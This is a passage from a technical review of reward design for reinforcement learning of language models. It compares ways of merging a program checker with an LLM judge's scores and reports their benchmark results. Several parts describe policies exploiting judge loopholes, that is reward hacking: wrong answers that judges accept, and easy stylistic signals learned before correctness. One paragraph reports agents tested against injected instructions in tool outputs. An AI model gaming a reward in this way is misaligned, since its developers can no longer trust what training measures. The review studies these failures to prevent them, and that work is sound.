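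With equal weights, a point of correctness and a point of brevity count the same, but brevity was much easier to learn. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward almost reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while correctness dipped. Correctness then recovered, more fully with GDPO. With GRPO, it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

*GDPO* tests the obvious remedy, lowering the weight on length, on a 7-billion-parameter model while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. It also tests giving the length reward only when the answer is correct, which makes the total reward a conditional bonus with λ equal to the length weight. The table gives accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, followed by the share of responses over 4,000 tokens, both in per cent. Before training, the model scored 55.4%, and 85.6% of its responses were over 4,000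 tokens.

| Length weight | GRPO, always paid | GDPO, always paid | GRPO, paid only if correct | GDPO, paid only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 | 53.3 / 29.2 | 57.7 / 12.3 |
| 0.75 | 51.2 / 2.5 | 54.4 / 1.5 | 55.5 / 38.3 | 56.0 / 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 52.1 / 2.3 | 53.8 / 0.8 | 56.5 / 43.8 | 57.7 / 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 53.3 / 4.9 | 54.7 / 3.9 | 56.8 / 51.2 | 57.7 / 32.8 |

When the policy always received the length reward, cutting its weight to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of overlong responses. Even at 0.25, where correctness made up 80% of the total weight, fewer than 5% were too long. A lower weight slows the move towards short answers, but the policy has hundreds of steps to complete it. GRPO also cancels the weight on prompts where every answer is wrong, as it did in Li and colleagues' experiments with brevity.

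Rewarding brevity only in correct answers had a much larger effect. At a weight of 1, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO and from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO. The share of overlong responses also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3% with GDPO and from 2.1% to 29.2% with GRPO. The GDPO model was more accurate and far less verbose than the model before training, while the GRPO model was still less accurate.

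AIME has only 30 problems, so a gain of 4.6 points is between one and two problems, though each figure averages 16 attempts at every problem. Averaged over five benchmarks, the change raised GDPO's accuracy from 68.8 to 70.4 and left GRPO's at 68.3. GRPO's accuracy rose to between 70.0 and 70.6, but only with a smaller weight λ on the conditional length reward. The advantage of the conditional reward therefore does not depend on GDPO.

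The rise in overlong responses follows from the derivatives. Under a conditional bonus, the derivative of expected reward is λp for brevity among correct answers and zero for brevity among wrong ones, so the pressure to be brief is weakest on problems the policy usually fails. On MATH, where the GDPO model was right 93.9% of the time, only 1.4% of its responses were too long. Hard problems also need longer solutions, so the pass rate probably explains only part of the difference.

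*GDPO* concludes that changing the length reward's weight has more predictable effects once that reward depends on correctness. This holds for GRPO, where each cut to the weight increased the share of overlong AIME responses. With GDPO, however, that share rose from 12.3% to 31.9% at the first cut and then barely changed.

A programming experiment in the same work included a third reward for every program that ran without crashing, even if its output was wrong. On the CodeContests benchmark, this reward cut the share of GDPO's programs that crashed from 13.2% to 2.5%, but the share of tests passed stayed at about 66%. The reward had mostly turned programs that crashed into programs that ran but still failed. With GRPO, it cut crashes from 14.1% to 3.9% and raised the share of tests passed from 63.2% to 65.6%, so it can also help a policy learn to write working programs.

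### How far a length rule can stand in for a judge

The length experiments are good evidence that a policy can learn an easy signal first even when its weight is small. If a rubric judge gives credit for headings or a paragraph of caveats, the policy will probably learn to add them before it learns to find the right revenue table, because adding them is easier.

The conflict with correctness may not carry over from a hard length limit to a rubric. The limit removes working the policy needs to solve the problem, which probably explains much of the early dip. A rubric that rewards the prescribed table and the decomposition encourages steps that make the right figure more likely. In Salimi and colleagues' experiments, accuracy improved even though judged reasoning had a weight of two thirds.

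A length rule also can't be gamed, and its reward stops increasing once every response is under the limit. A judge's score can keep rising after the responses stop improving, as it did with Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge. The length experiments therefore provide little evidence about training beyond that point.

Ease of learning matters for judge errors too. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained policies on a judge's verdict alone. For each flaw, they multiplied how often the starting policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the first flaw exploited was the one with the highest product. Exploits can be ordinary wrong solutions that the judge accepts, as in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), where they emerged from training on school-level maths problems. Such solutions raise f under a weighted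 sum or bands, but earn nothing under a gate with a reliable checker.

### When nearly every answer passes

A check that almost every answer passes gives the policy little to learn from. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Razin, Wang and colleagues prove that training is slow when a reward barely separates the answers the policy is likely to give, however accurate it is. They measure this separation by the reward's variance. Their lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement doubles when the variance falls to an eighth of its value.

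A pass/fail check with pass rate p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% and about 0.01 at 99%. Suppose the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, and so a variance of 0.04, throughout training. In an equally weighted sum, the check then contributes about six times as much variance as the judge at a pass rate of 50%, roughly the same amount at 96%, and about a quarter as much at 99%. At that point most of the differences between answers' rewards come from the judge, even though the weights have not changed.

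The same shift appears group by group. With 16 answers per prompt, every answer passes in about 19% of groups when the pass rate is 90%, and in about 85% when it is 99%. In those groups, the weighted sum, gate, conditional bonus and bands all give GRPO the same advantages. The weight and band width cancel, as they do when every answer fails, and here λ cancels too.

The rules still differ in groups that contain a failure, and those groups limit how far the judge can pull the pass rate back down. Take a policy with p = 0.99, q = 0.6 and f = 0.2. The derivatives give the rise in quality that would make up for losing one point of pass rate:

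| Rule | Points of quality that offset one lost point of pass rate |
|---|---|
| Plain gate | 0.6 |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Conditional bonus, λ = 1 | 1.6 |
| Bands, half-width 0.05 | 10.5 |

The plain gate protects a high pass rate least, even though it never rewards a failing answer. If a new style of answer raises the judge's score by one point and lowers the pass rate by one point, the gate rewards the change and the other three rules discourage it.

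Developers who discard groups with identical rewards may not notice the shift towards the judge. When the check is the only reward, that filter removes every group whose answers all pass. Once the judge's scores are part of the reward, the answers in such a group no longer tie, so the filter keeps it and the judge alone determines the update. To prevent this, developers can filter on the check's results instead of the total reward, or add prompts that the policy still sometimes fails.

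## How differences of scale distort training

In GRPO, a signal's influence on the update depends on its effective weight, which is its weight multiplied by how much it varies within the group. A judge whose scores vary widely can therefore dominate training even with a small weight. If it gives nearly every answer 0.8, it has almost no influence even with a large one.

The easiest mistake is to add scores that use different scales. Suppose the judge grades the four revenue answers from 0 to 10 and the developer adds each grade to the 0/1 check. The table shows the result. Its last column applies decoupled normalization, a remedy explained below.

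| Answer | Check | Judge, 0–10 | Sum | Advantage, GRPO on the sum | Advantage, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 10 | +1.24 | +2.14 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 5 | −0.41 | +0.39 |
| C | 0 | 8 | 8 | +0.58 | −0.21 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1.40 | −2.31 |

Training with GRPO on the sum discourages B, which has the right figure, and encourages C, which has the wrong one. Both signals have a weight of 1, but the standard deviation within the group is 0.5 for the check and 2.86 for the judge, so the judge has almost six times the influence. If both signals were rescaled to 0–1, the equivalent sum would give the check 1/11 of the total weight.

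Dividing the grades by 10 fixes the ranking of B and C but doesn't give the two signals equal influence. The standard deviation of the judge's grades becomes 0.29, so the check now counts 1.7 times as much as the judge. The ratio also changes during training, because the check's standard deviation shrinks as the pass rate nears 100%.

### Rescaling each signal separately

Decoupled normalization, the method in *GDPO*, standardises the signals before adding them. For each group, it subtracts the check's mean from every check result and divides by the check's standard deviation, then does the same for the judge. It adds the two standardised values, with weights if the developer wants them:

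A = w₁ × A(check) + w₂ × A(judge)

A last step divides these totals by their standard deviation over the whole training batch, so that adding more signals doesn't make the updates larger. In *GDPO*'s experiments, training sometimes failed to converge without this step.

The table's last column shows the equally weighted totals before the batch step. B is now above C, and the result would be the same whether the judge graded from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100.

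*GDPO* also argues that summing rewards before normalizing them loses information. Suppose a group has two answers and two pass/fail signals. GRPO on the sum gives advantages of +1 and −1 whether the better answer wins on one signal or both. Normalizing each signal separately gives ±1 for a win on one signal and ±2 for a win on both, so a clearer win produces a larger update.

In another example, *GDPO* states that decoupled normalization would give non-zero advantages, but they are all zero. Two of three answers pass only the first signal, and the third passes only the second. Every answer has a total of 1, so GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero. Decoupled normalization gives the same result because each answer's second score is 1 minus its first, so its two standardized values cancel.

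Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to continuous scores in *BalCapRLa*. They train image-captioning models with judge-based scores for correctness, coverage and language quality. They prove that if a developer adds the scores before normalizing them, GRPO can't distinguish two versions of an answer with the same total, while decoupled normalization can. They also report that decoupled normalization produces better captions than GRPO on the summed scores.

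Within any one group, however, decoupled normalization is still a weighted sum. It multiplies each signal by one divided by that signal's standard deviation, so the weights change from group to group. Reversals are therefore possible. With equal weights, a failing answer outranks a passing one when its lead in judge score is larger than

judge's standard deviation / check's standard deviation

In the revenue group, this threshold is 0.29/0.5, or about 0.57. C leads B by only 0.4, so B stays ahead. A judge whose scores are closer together lowers the threshold, as in this group:

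| Answer | Check | Judge | Advantage, GRPO on the sum | Advantage, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | 1 | 0.2 | +0.53 | −0.41 |
| Second pass | 1 | 0.5 | +1.31 | +1.00 |
| First fail | 0 | 0.8 | −0.53 | +0.41 |
| Second fail | 0 | 0.5 | −1.31 | −1.00 |

The plain sum ranks both passes above both fails, but decoupled normalization gives one pass a negative advantage and one fail a positive one. It would give the same advantages if the judge's scores were 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.50, because standardizing enlarges small differences and shrinks large ones. A wrong answer could then be reinforced because of a 0.02 difference that is probably noise.

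Putting more weight on the check prevents this, but the weight needed grows with group size. In a group of n answers, two judge scores can be at most √(2n) standard deviations apart, while a pass and a fail are always at least 2 of the check's standard deviations apart. The check's weight must therefore be more than √(n/2) times the judge's to rule out every reversal. That is about 1.4 times for groups of 4, 2.8 times for groups of 16 and 5.7 times for groups of 64.

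Most groups are far from this worst case. If the weights are equal, half the answers pass, and the judge's scores follow a normal distribution unrelated to the check, a random failing answer outranks a random passing one about 8% of the time. At a pass rate of 10% or 90%, this happens about 1% of the time.

### How well it works on tool calls

*GDPO*'s tool-calling experiment is the clearest test of decoupled normalization with mismatched scales. Given a request, the model must call the right software functions with the right parameters. A correctness reward between −3 and 3 measures how well its calls match a reference, and a format reward of 0 or 1 checks the output's structure. Each run used 4,000 training examples, four answers per prompt and 100 steps. The table gives average percentage scores on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard over five runs.

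| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 31.9 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 39.2 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GDPO | 40.9 | 82.2 |

GDPO's advantage over GRPO is consistent but modest. The run without the division earned about as much correctness reward as GDPO during training, but the model never learned the format.

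*GDPO* attributes the failure to instability, but the difference in scale may be enough to explain it. When all four answers earn the same correctness reward, GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges a difference in format reward to a full-size update. Without the division, two answers can differ by at most one point in format reward, compared with six in correctness reward. The untrained model also got the format right less than 5% of the time, so most groups of four contained no correctly formatted answer.

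Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, ran a similar comparison on the 3-billion-parameter model and found a larger gap. GDPO produced the correct format 93.8% of the time, compared with 64.4% for GRPO on the summed rewards. GDPO's accuracy was 36.4%, compared with 27.8% for GRPO, when scored in the style of the training data, but the difference was much smaller under the leaderboard's own scoring, at 52.1% and 51.3%.

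On graduate-level science questions, the same work found almost no difference between the two methods for either Qwen model it tested. Decoupled normalization seems to help most when one signal has a much larger range than the other, so a developer who has already put the check and the judge on the same scale will probably gain less from it.

### When only the judge's scores vary

HERO, the check-first method of Tao and colleagues, keeps scores within narrow bands. These bands don't keep the update small when every answer fails, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the bands' width.

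Suppose four answers all fail and are equally bad, but a noisy judge gives them 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49. With a reward band from −0.05 to 0.05, HERO turns these scores into rewards of 0.05, 0, 0 and −0.05. Their standard deviation is 0.035, and dividing by it gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A band from −1 to 1 would give the same advantages. The nonzero advantages come only from noise, yet they are larger than the ±1 that the check alone gives to right and wrong answers in a group where half pass.

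Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, derive a lower bound on the random error that this division puts into the update. They treat each reward as the answer's true average reward plus random noise. For K answers to a prompt, the error in the estimated update (its mean squared distance from the true one) is at least

(1/K) × (noise variance / reward variance) × G

G is the average squared length of the gradient of an answer's log-probability, which measures how strongly one answer can move the model's parameters. Wang and colleagues describe the bound as growing in inverse proportion to the reward variance. But this growth has a limit, because the reward variance includes the noise, so the ratio, which is the noise's share of that variance, can't exceed 1.

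Suppose the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the answers don't differ in true quality, and the check and judge have equal weights. If half the answers pass, noise makes up about 1% of the reward variance. If they all fail, it makes up 100%, so the update is entirely noise. Averaging several runs of the judge doesn't help here, because dividing by the rewards' standard deviation enlarges whatever noise is left. Averaging does help when the failing answers differ in quality, because more of the variance then reflects that difference.

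As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose training only on the prompts with the highest reward variance. They tested this on agents that solve puzzles, navigate and answer maths questions, with rewards from the environment rather than a judge. Under GRPO, filtering raised the best success rate on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 12.1% to 21.1%. It added one or two points on two maths tasks and lowered the score on a navigation task by three points. With Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, filtering changed every result by less than 1.5 points.

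This fits the idea that low-variance prompts are harmful because of the division. However, PPO doesn't divide by each prompt's standard deviation either, and filtering still raised its average by 6.9 points. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the harm to the other terms in the training objective, such as the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which stay at full strength on prompts where the reward provides little signal.

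The filter also conflicts with the purpose of HERO's bands. With equal weights, the revenue group has a reward variance of 0.10. A group of four failing answers with judge scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 has a variance of 0.0125, so the filter would drop that group first. Bands and weighted sums are meant to preserve the differences between answers in such groups, which a hard gate would remove.

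Skipping the division keeps these groups but reduces their influence. The four noisy answers would then have advantages of 0.05, 0, 0 and −0.05, and the width of the band would matter again. Chambon and colleagues trained this way in their experiments with code speed, and lowering the speed bonus had the intended effect. The risk, as the tool-calling run shows, is that a signal with a small range may be too weak to learn from.

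A compromise is to raise the small constant that implementations add to the standard deviation. With a constant of 0.1, the largest advantage in the noisy group falls from 1.41 to 0.37. In a group where half the answers pass, the advantages from the check fall only from 1 to 0.83.

### Why a prompt's weight can disappear

HERO also multiplies by a difficulty weight, which is larger for prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely. Whether this has any effect depends on when the multiplication happens. If it comes before GRPO's normalization, a weight m turns each reward r into m × r. The mean becomes m times as large, and so does the standard deviation:

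(m × r − m × mean) / (m × std) = (r − mean) / std

Doubling the rewards for a hard prompt leaves its advantages unchanged, because dividing by the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards cancels the weight. The same applies to any other positive multiplier that all the answers to a prompt share, such as a bonus for important customers. For the multiplier to have an effect, the code must apply it to the advantages after the division, or skip the division.

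This affects how to interpret Tao and colleagues' results, in which HERO scored 3.8 points higher on HardVerify-Math with the difficulty weight than without it. If the code applied the weight before a standard GRPO division, the two runs were equivalent and the gain is due to chance, which would not be surprising on such a small test. A developer copying the method can check this by printing the advantages for one group with and without the weight.

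### Dividing by correlations instead

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep the summed reward but change what GRPO divides it by. They start from the fact that the variance of a sum equals the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts. With a check and a judge, that is

variance of sum = variance of check + variance of judge + 2 × covariance

When the signals rise and fall together, their covariance is positive, which makes the divisor larger and the update smaller. When they conflict, the update is larger. But the signal with the widest range dominates this calculation. In an example by Hu and colleagues with three rewards, one large-scale reward supplies 91% of the total variance, so a correlation of 0.98 between the other two hardly affects the divisor.

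CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with a correlation, which doesn't depend on scale. When the check and the judge's score both vary within a group, the divisor becomes √(2 + 2ρ), where ρ is their correlation in that group. If only one of them varies, the divisor is 1.

The second case is the one that matters when every answer in a group fails. The divisor no longer shrinks with the judge's weight, so the weight doesn't cancel. With equal weights, failing answers with judge scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 get advantages of +0.15, +0.05, −0.05 and −0.15 under CorrGRPO, compared with +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 under GRPO. Giving the check 90% of the weight would cut CorrGRPO's advantages to a fifth of these values.

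Hu and colleagues prove that in a group where both signals vary, CorrGRPO multiplies all of GRPO's advantages by the same positive number. It therefore can't correct a bad ranking, so if a judge on a 0–10 scale puts C above B, C stays above B. The multiplication only changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others and to the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Hu and colleagues trained coding models with seven rewards, including ones for code that runs, passes every test, resembles a reference solution and executes quickly. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on four benchmarks.

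| Model size | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 28.1 |
| 1.5B | 32.5 | 35.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| 3B | 41.9 | 43.3 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
| 7B | 47.6 | 47.3 | 48.9 | 51.5 |

CorrGRPO has the best average at every model size, while GDPO is clearly better than GRPO only at 7 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 24.1% of the 228 test problems from the same source as the training data, up from 15.8% with GRPO. But its programs ran without errors less often (80.7% against 85.5%).

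The gains extended to agents that must finish a task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. On a benchmark the agents had not trained on, CorrGRPO cut the success rate of these attacks from 9–14% to 6–8%. In their training environment, the combined score for usefulness and security rose from 60.1 to 89.6 for the smallest model but fell slightly, from 80.3 to 79.6, for the largest.

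These results show that changing only the relative size of each prompt's update can matter a good deal. They are weaker evidence for using correlations in particular, because CorrGRPO also stops enlarging small reward differences, and the main coding comparison doesn't include GRPO without the division, which would separate the two effects.

### Unequal scales inside the judge's score

A judge's total can hide the same problem, because judges separate good answers from bad ones more sharply on some criteria than on others. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, call this separation a criterion's reward gain:

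gain = average score when the answer meets the criterion − average score when it doesn't

A criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by its gain, which is the difference between its average score when an answer meets it and when an answer doesn't. Suppose the judge gives "uses the prescribed table" an average of 0.9 when an answer meets it and 0.1 when it doesn't, and gives "explains the change clearly" 0.6 and 0.5. With equal weights, the first criterion has eight times the influence of the second. A program's check that never makes mistakes has a gain of 1, so at the same weight it has more influence than either.

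Equalising the gains, which seems like the obvious correction, made a judge's ranking of answers worse in five of the six cases Fan and colleagues tested (three types of score on two datasets). Using labels that recorded which criteria each answer met, they measured how often the judge's total put a whole group of answers in the right order, with answers that met more criteria scoring higher. With the raw scores of a small judge, Mistral-7B, equalising reduced the share of perfectly ordered groups from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on the other.

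Rescaling a weak criterion also amplifies its noise. In the revenue example, suppose the noise on both criteria has a standard deviation of 0.1. Dividing by the gains raises it to 1.0 for "explains the change clearly" and 0.125 for "uses the prescribed table", so the vaguer criterion adds more noise to the total. When a judge is unsure about a criterion, a low gain usefully limits that criterion's influence.

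Decoupled normalization divides each signal by its standard deviation rather than its gain, but it also enlarges a judge's scores when they barely distinguish the answers. Giving the signals equal influence makes sense only when they are about equally informative.

Unequal gains can still do harm. For Mistral-7B, the raw scores ordered 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better answer and 86.4% when it favoured the worse one. Fan and colleagues limit the imbalance, rather than remove it, with a method called Dual-Center Clipping. It collects every score the judge gave the group, splits the scores into a low and a high cluster, and finds the median of each. It then raises any score below the lower median to that value and lowers any score above the upper median to that value, so a single extreme score can no longer outweigh several moderate ones.

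The table gives the percentage of groups whose answers are in exactly the right order. "Probability" means the judge's estimated probability that the answer meets the criterion. The RubricHub-6 groups are harder, with six answers and 16 criteria each.

| Judge and dataset | Raw scores | Yes/no marks | Probability | Dual-Center Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.3 | 31.4 | 74.6 | 77.2 |
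| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.9 | 2.3 | 13.5 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.9 | 62.8 | 85.1 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 37.0 | 17.2 | 36.1 | 42.1 |

Clipping helps, but a better judge helps far more. On a separate part of PointRubric, raw scores from the larger judge narrowly beat clipped ones, 81.6 to 81.0. Yes/no marks do badly here because they produce many ties, which this measure counts as errors. This doesn't contradict Shu and colleagues' finding that yes/no marks work better than fractional ones in training.

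The choice made a larger difference in reinforcement learning. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing prompts that had 31 or 32 criteria each, using three random seeds per method. The average score on WritingBench rose from 43.3 before training to 45.8 with raw scores, 48.5 with probabilities and 52.2 with clipping. The reward included no program check, so the experiment supports clipping only as a way to build the judge's score before a developer combines it with a check.

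### Using ranks instead of scores

A more drastic solution is to discard the size of the scores. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) sorts the answers to a prompt by reward and spaces their advantages evenly from +2 for the best to −2 for the worst. In a group of four, the advantages are always +2, +0.67, −0.67 and −2.

Converting rewards to ranks removes any effect of stretching or shifting the final reward, but it preserves any mistake in the ordering. If a developer adds a 0–10 grade to the check, C still ranks above B and gets +0.67. The developer could instead sort by the check first and use the judge to break ties, which would give a check-first ordering without having to choose a band width.

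That combination has its own weaknesses. The step from the worst pass to the best fail is no larger than the step between two passes, so the check affects only the order of the answers, not the size of the gaps between them. If seven of eight answers pass, the three lowest-ranked passes get negative advantages. If all the answers are equally good, noise in the judge's scores still determines which gets +2 and which gets −2.

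Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on summaries, chat and instruction following, using a reward model's scores and no pass/fail check. They argued that reward models learn which of two answers is better, but not by how much. They used GPT-5 to compare the outputs of their method, GOPO, with GRPO's. With the 8-billion-parameter model, GOPO won 52% to 61% of comparisons on summaries and 46% to 59% on chat, depending on the training step and sampling settings. It also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

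Some of that speed may come from larger updates. Choi and colleagues calculate that the squared size of the random part of GOPO's gradient is 4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1)) times that of GRPO's, where G is the number of answers in a group. That is 1.7 times for the groups of eight they used, and 2.2 times for groups of four. GOPO's policies also moved away from the starting model faster. Comparing GOPO with GRPO scaled to the same update size would show how much of the gain comes from using ranks.

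### Batches with and without checks

Many training sets mix prompts that have a check with prompts that only a judge can grade, such as a request for a cover letter. Responses to the two kinds of prompt are never compared within a group, but both kinds contribute to the same update, and the normalization determines how much influence each has.

The table compares three groups. The first is the revenue group with equal weights. The other two come from judge-only prompts, one with scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and one on which the answers barely differ, with scores of 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47. Each entry is the standard deviation of the group's advantages, which measures how strongly that prompt affects the policy update.

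| Normalization | Checked prompt | Judge only, wide spread | Judge only, narrow spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| GDPO, before the batch step | 1.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CorrGRPO | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| GOPO | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.49 |

GRPO and GOPO give all three prompts the same influence, even though the scores that span a narrow range may be mostly noise. GDPO gives more influence to prompts on which two signals vary, and its batch step preserves the ratio of influence between prompts because it divides every advantage by the same number. Adding a check to a prompt therefore increases that prompt's influence under GDPO, especially if the check and the judge tend to agree.

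Without the division, or with CorrGRPO, a prompt affects training in proportion to how much its rewards differ. This protects the policy from the third group, but it also means that a judge that scores most cover letters between 0.6 and 0.7 has little effect. The developer may have wanted the judge-only prompts to matter more.

Rescaling the rewards for judge-only prompts may not help under GRPO. Weng and colleagues divide by a smaller total weight when a prompt has no constraints that a program can check, which keeps rewards on the same scale across prompts. GRPO's normalization cancels that divisor because it is the same for every answer to the prompt. A developer who wants checked prompts to count twice as much can double those prompts' advantages after normalization or sample the prompts twice as often.

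### Training a separate policy for each signal

All these methods combine the signals into one number per answer before updating the policy, and Liang and colleagues object to that step. Rescaling can balance two signals, but if one would raise an answer's probability and the other would lower it, they still push the same parameters in opposite directions. For answer B, decoupled normalization adds +1.00 from the check to −0.61 from the judge, so the judge's score cancels most of the check's push. They argue that this produces a compromise policy that does worse on every signal than it could.

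Their alternative, PRISM, mixes policies instead of rewards. It trains one "positive" policy for each signal and one "negative" policy on answers that score badly on any signal. The policies share a single language model, and a short learned prefix selects which one the model acts as. To choose the next token, PRISM takes a weighted sum of the positive policies' raw token scores and subtracts a multiple of the negative policy's scores. A developer can change the weights after training.

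The table gives the percentage of answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, that were both correct and in the required format. "Product" multiplies the two rewards, as a plain gate does.

| Model | GRPO, sum | GRPO, product | GDPO | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 6.3 | 9.6 | 8.7 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21.2 | 11.2 | 21.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.5 | 24.1 | 26.8 | 28.6 |

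The large gain in the first row comes mostly from format. PRISM's answers had the right format 81% of the time, compared with 28% for the best alternative, while accuracy rose only from 30.8% to 33.0%. Liang and colleagues also report an overall lead of 8.0 points for the smaller Qwen model, but that figure contains an arithmetic error. The three GPQA scores behind it average 47.6, not 58.45, and correcting this reduces the lead to 2.6 points.

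On tool calls, PRISM and GDPO were about equally accurate by the training data's scoring (36.2% and 36.4%). PRISM did better on format and scored 1.3 points higher on the leaderboard's own measure. On chat prompts with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, PRISM scored slightly higher than the other methods, which had nearly identical scores.

PRISM doesn't fully remove the conflict it was designed to avoid, because every positive policy still updates the shared model. It also takes more compute to run, because with a check and a judge the model must process each token three times, though it can do so in parallel.

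A more basic difficulty for a task like the revenue question is that the judge's positive policy learns from the judge's score alone, so it has the same incentive to write convincing answers with wrong figures as a policy trained without a check. Only the check's policy and the negative policy counteract this, to a degree that depends on the mixing weights. The developer must still choose those weights, as with a weighted sum, but can change them without another training run.

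## What each rule does when the checker or the judge is wrong

A gate keeps the judge's scores for failing answers out of the reward. This blocks inflated scores, but it also denies credit to right answers that the checker wrongly rejects. A weighted sum counts the judge's score in both cases. The revenue group illustrates this when we introduce one error at a time. The checker might reject A's correct figure because A gives it in thousands, or accept C's wrong figure because it falls within the rounding tolerance. The judge might give D 1.0 instead of 0.2 for confident prose, or give B 1.0 instead of 0.4 because it overlooks the missing decomposition.

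Each cell gives the affected answer's GRPO advantage before and after the error. The conditional bonus has λ = 1 and the bands have a half-width of 0.05.

| Error | Sum, w = 0.2 | Sum, w = 0.5 | Plain gate | Conditional bonus | Bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False fail on A | +1.32 → +0.98 | +1.29 → +0.18 | +1.55 → −0.58 | +1.27 → −0.58 | +1.09 → −0.48 |
| False pass on C | +0.29 → +0.77 | −0.43 → +0.70 | −0.88 → +0.77 | −0.98 → +0.69 | −0.90 → +0.62 |
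| Inflated score on D, which fails | −1.47 → +0.53 | −1.37 → −0.65 | −0.88 → −0.88 | −0.98 → −0.98 | −1.09 → −0.90 |
| Inflated score on B, which passes | −0.15 → +0.97 | +0.51 → +1.02 | +0.20 → +1.10 | +0.68 → +1.05 | +0.90 → +1.09 |

When the checker wrongly fails A, the best answer in the group, only the weighted sums still encourage it. The bands rank A first among the failing answers but still discourage it. Widening them to a half-width of 0.2 would raise A's advantage to −0.10.

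None of the rules blocks C's false pass. Under the plain gate, it also lowers B's advantage from +0.20 to −0.35, because C's high judge score raises the group's mean reward above B's. The plain gate can cancel a false pass only when the second signal is low, as VARL's discriminator score was for edited tests, but here it is high.

D's inflated score has no effect under either gate. With bands, D overtakes C but stays below both passing answers. With the weighted sum, D stays below B at w = 0.5, but at w = 0.2 training encourages D and pushes B down to −1.31.

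With B's score inflated, every rule now ranks B above A, so training reinforces the decomposition less. The bands change B's advantage least.

Checker errors often affect several answers to the same prompt, because the answers share a format that the checker can't read. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a correlation of 0.53 between the failures of eight answers to one prompt, although shared difficulty may explain part of it. If the checker rejects both A and B, every answer in the group fails and the gates give no update. The sum and the bands then depend only on the judge's scores, which encourages A but also C, and discourages B.

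### The average effect of an unreliable checker

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what random checker errors do to GRPO. Let t be the share of right answers that the checker accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A right answer then earns t on average and a wrong one earns f, so the average gap between their advantages is

(t − f) / std

If a checker accepts a fraction t of right answers and a fraction f of wrong ones, the difference t − f is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts both equally often. As long as the difference is positive, errors slow learning without changing its direction. When it is negative, training makes the policy worse. Rad and colleagues added random errors to a checker for Python programs while training a 3-billion-parameter model, and the direction of learning did switch at t − f = 0.

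Checkers with the same t − f can lead to different scores, depending on which errors they make. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model in those experiments scored 20.8 with a clean checker. At t − f = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false fails and 14.6 when most were false passes.

A wrong reference answer can make t − f negative for a single prompt, because the checker then rejects every right answer and accepts any answer that shares the reference's mistake. Better optimization may not fix this. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that two common refinements of GRPO, adaptive clipping and dynamic sampling, did no better than plain GRPO on data with truly wrong labels.

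The same arithmetic extends to the merging rules. Let a be the judge's average score for right answers and b its average score for wrong ones, and assume that the checker's errors are unrelated to the judge's scores. A right answer's average reward then exceeds a wrong answer's by

weighted sum: w(t − f) + (1 − w)(a − b)

plain gate: ta − fb

conditional bonus: (t − f) + λ(ta − fb)

bands, without the rescaling: (t − f) + 2β(a − b)

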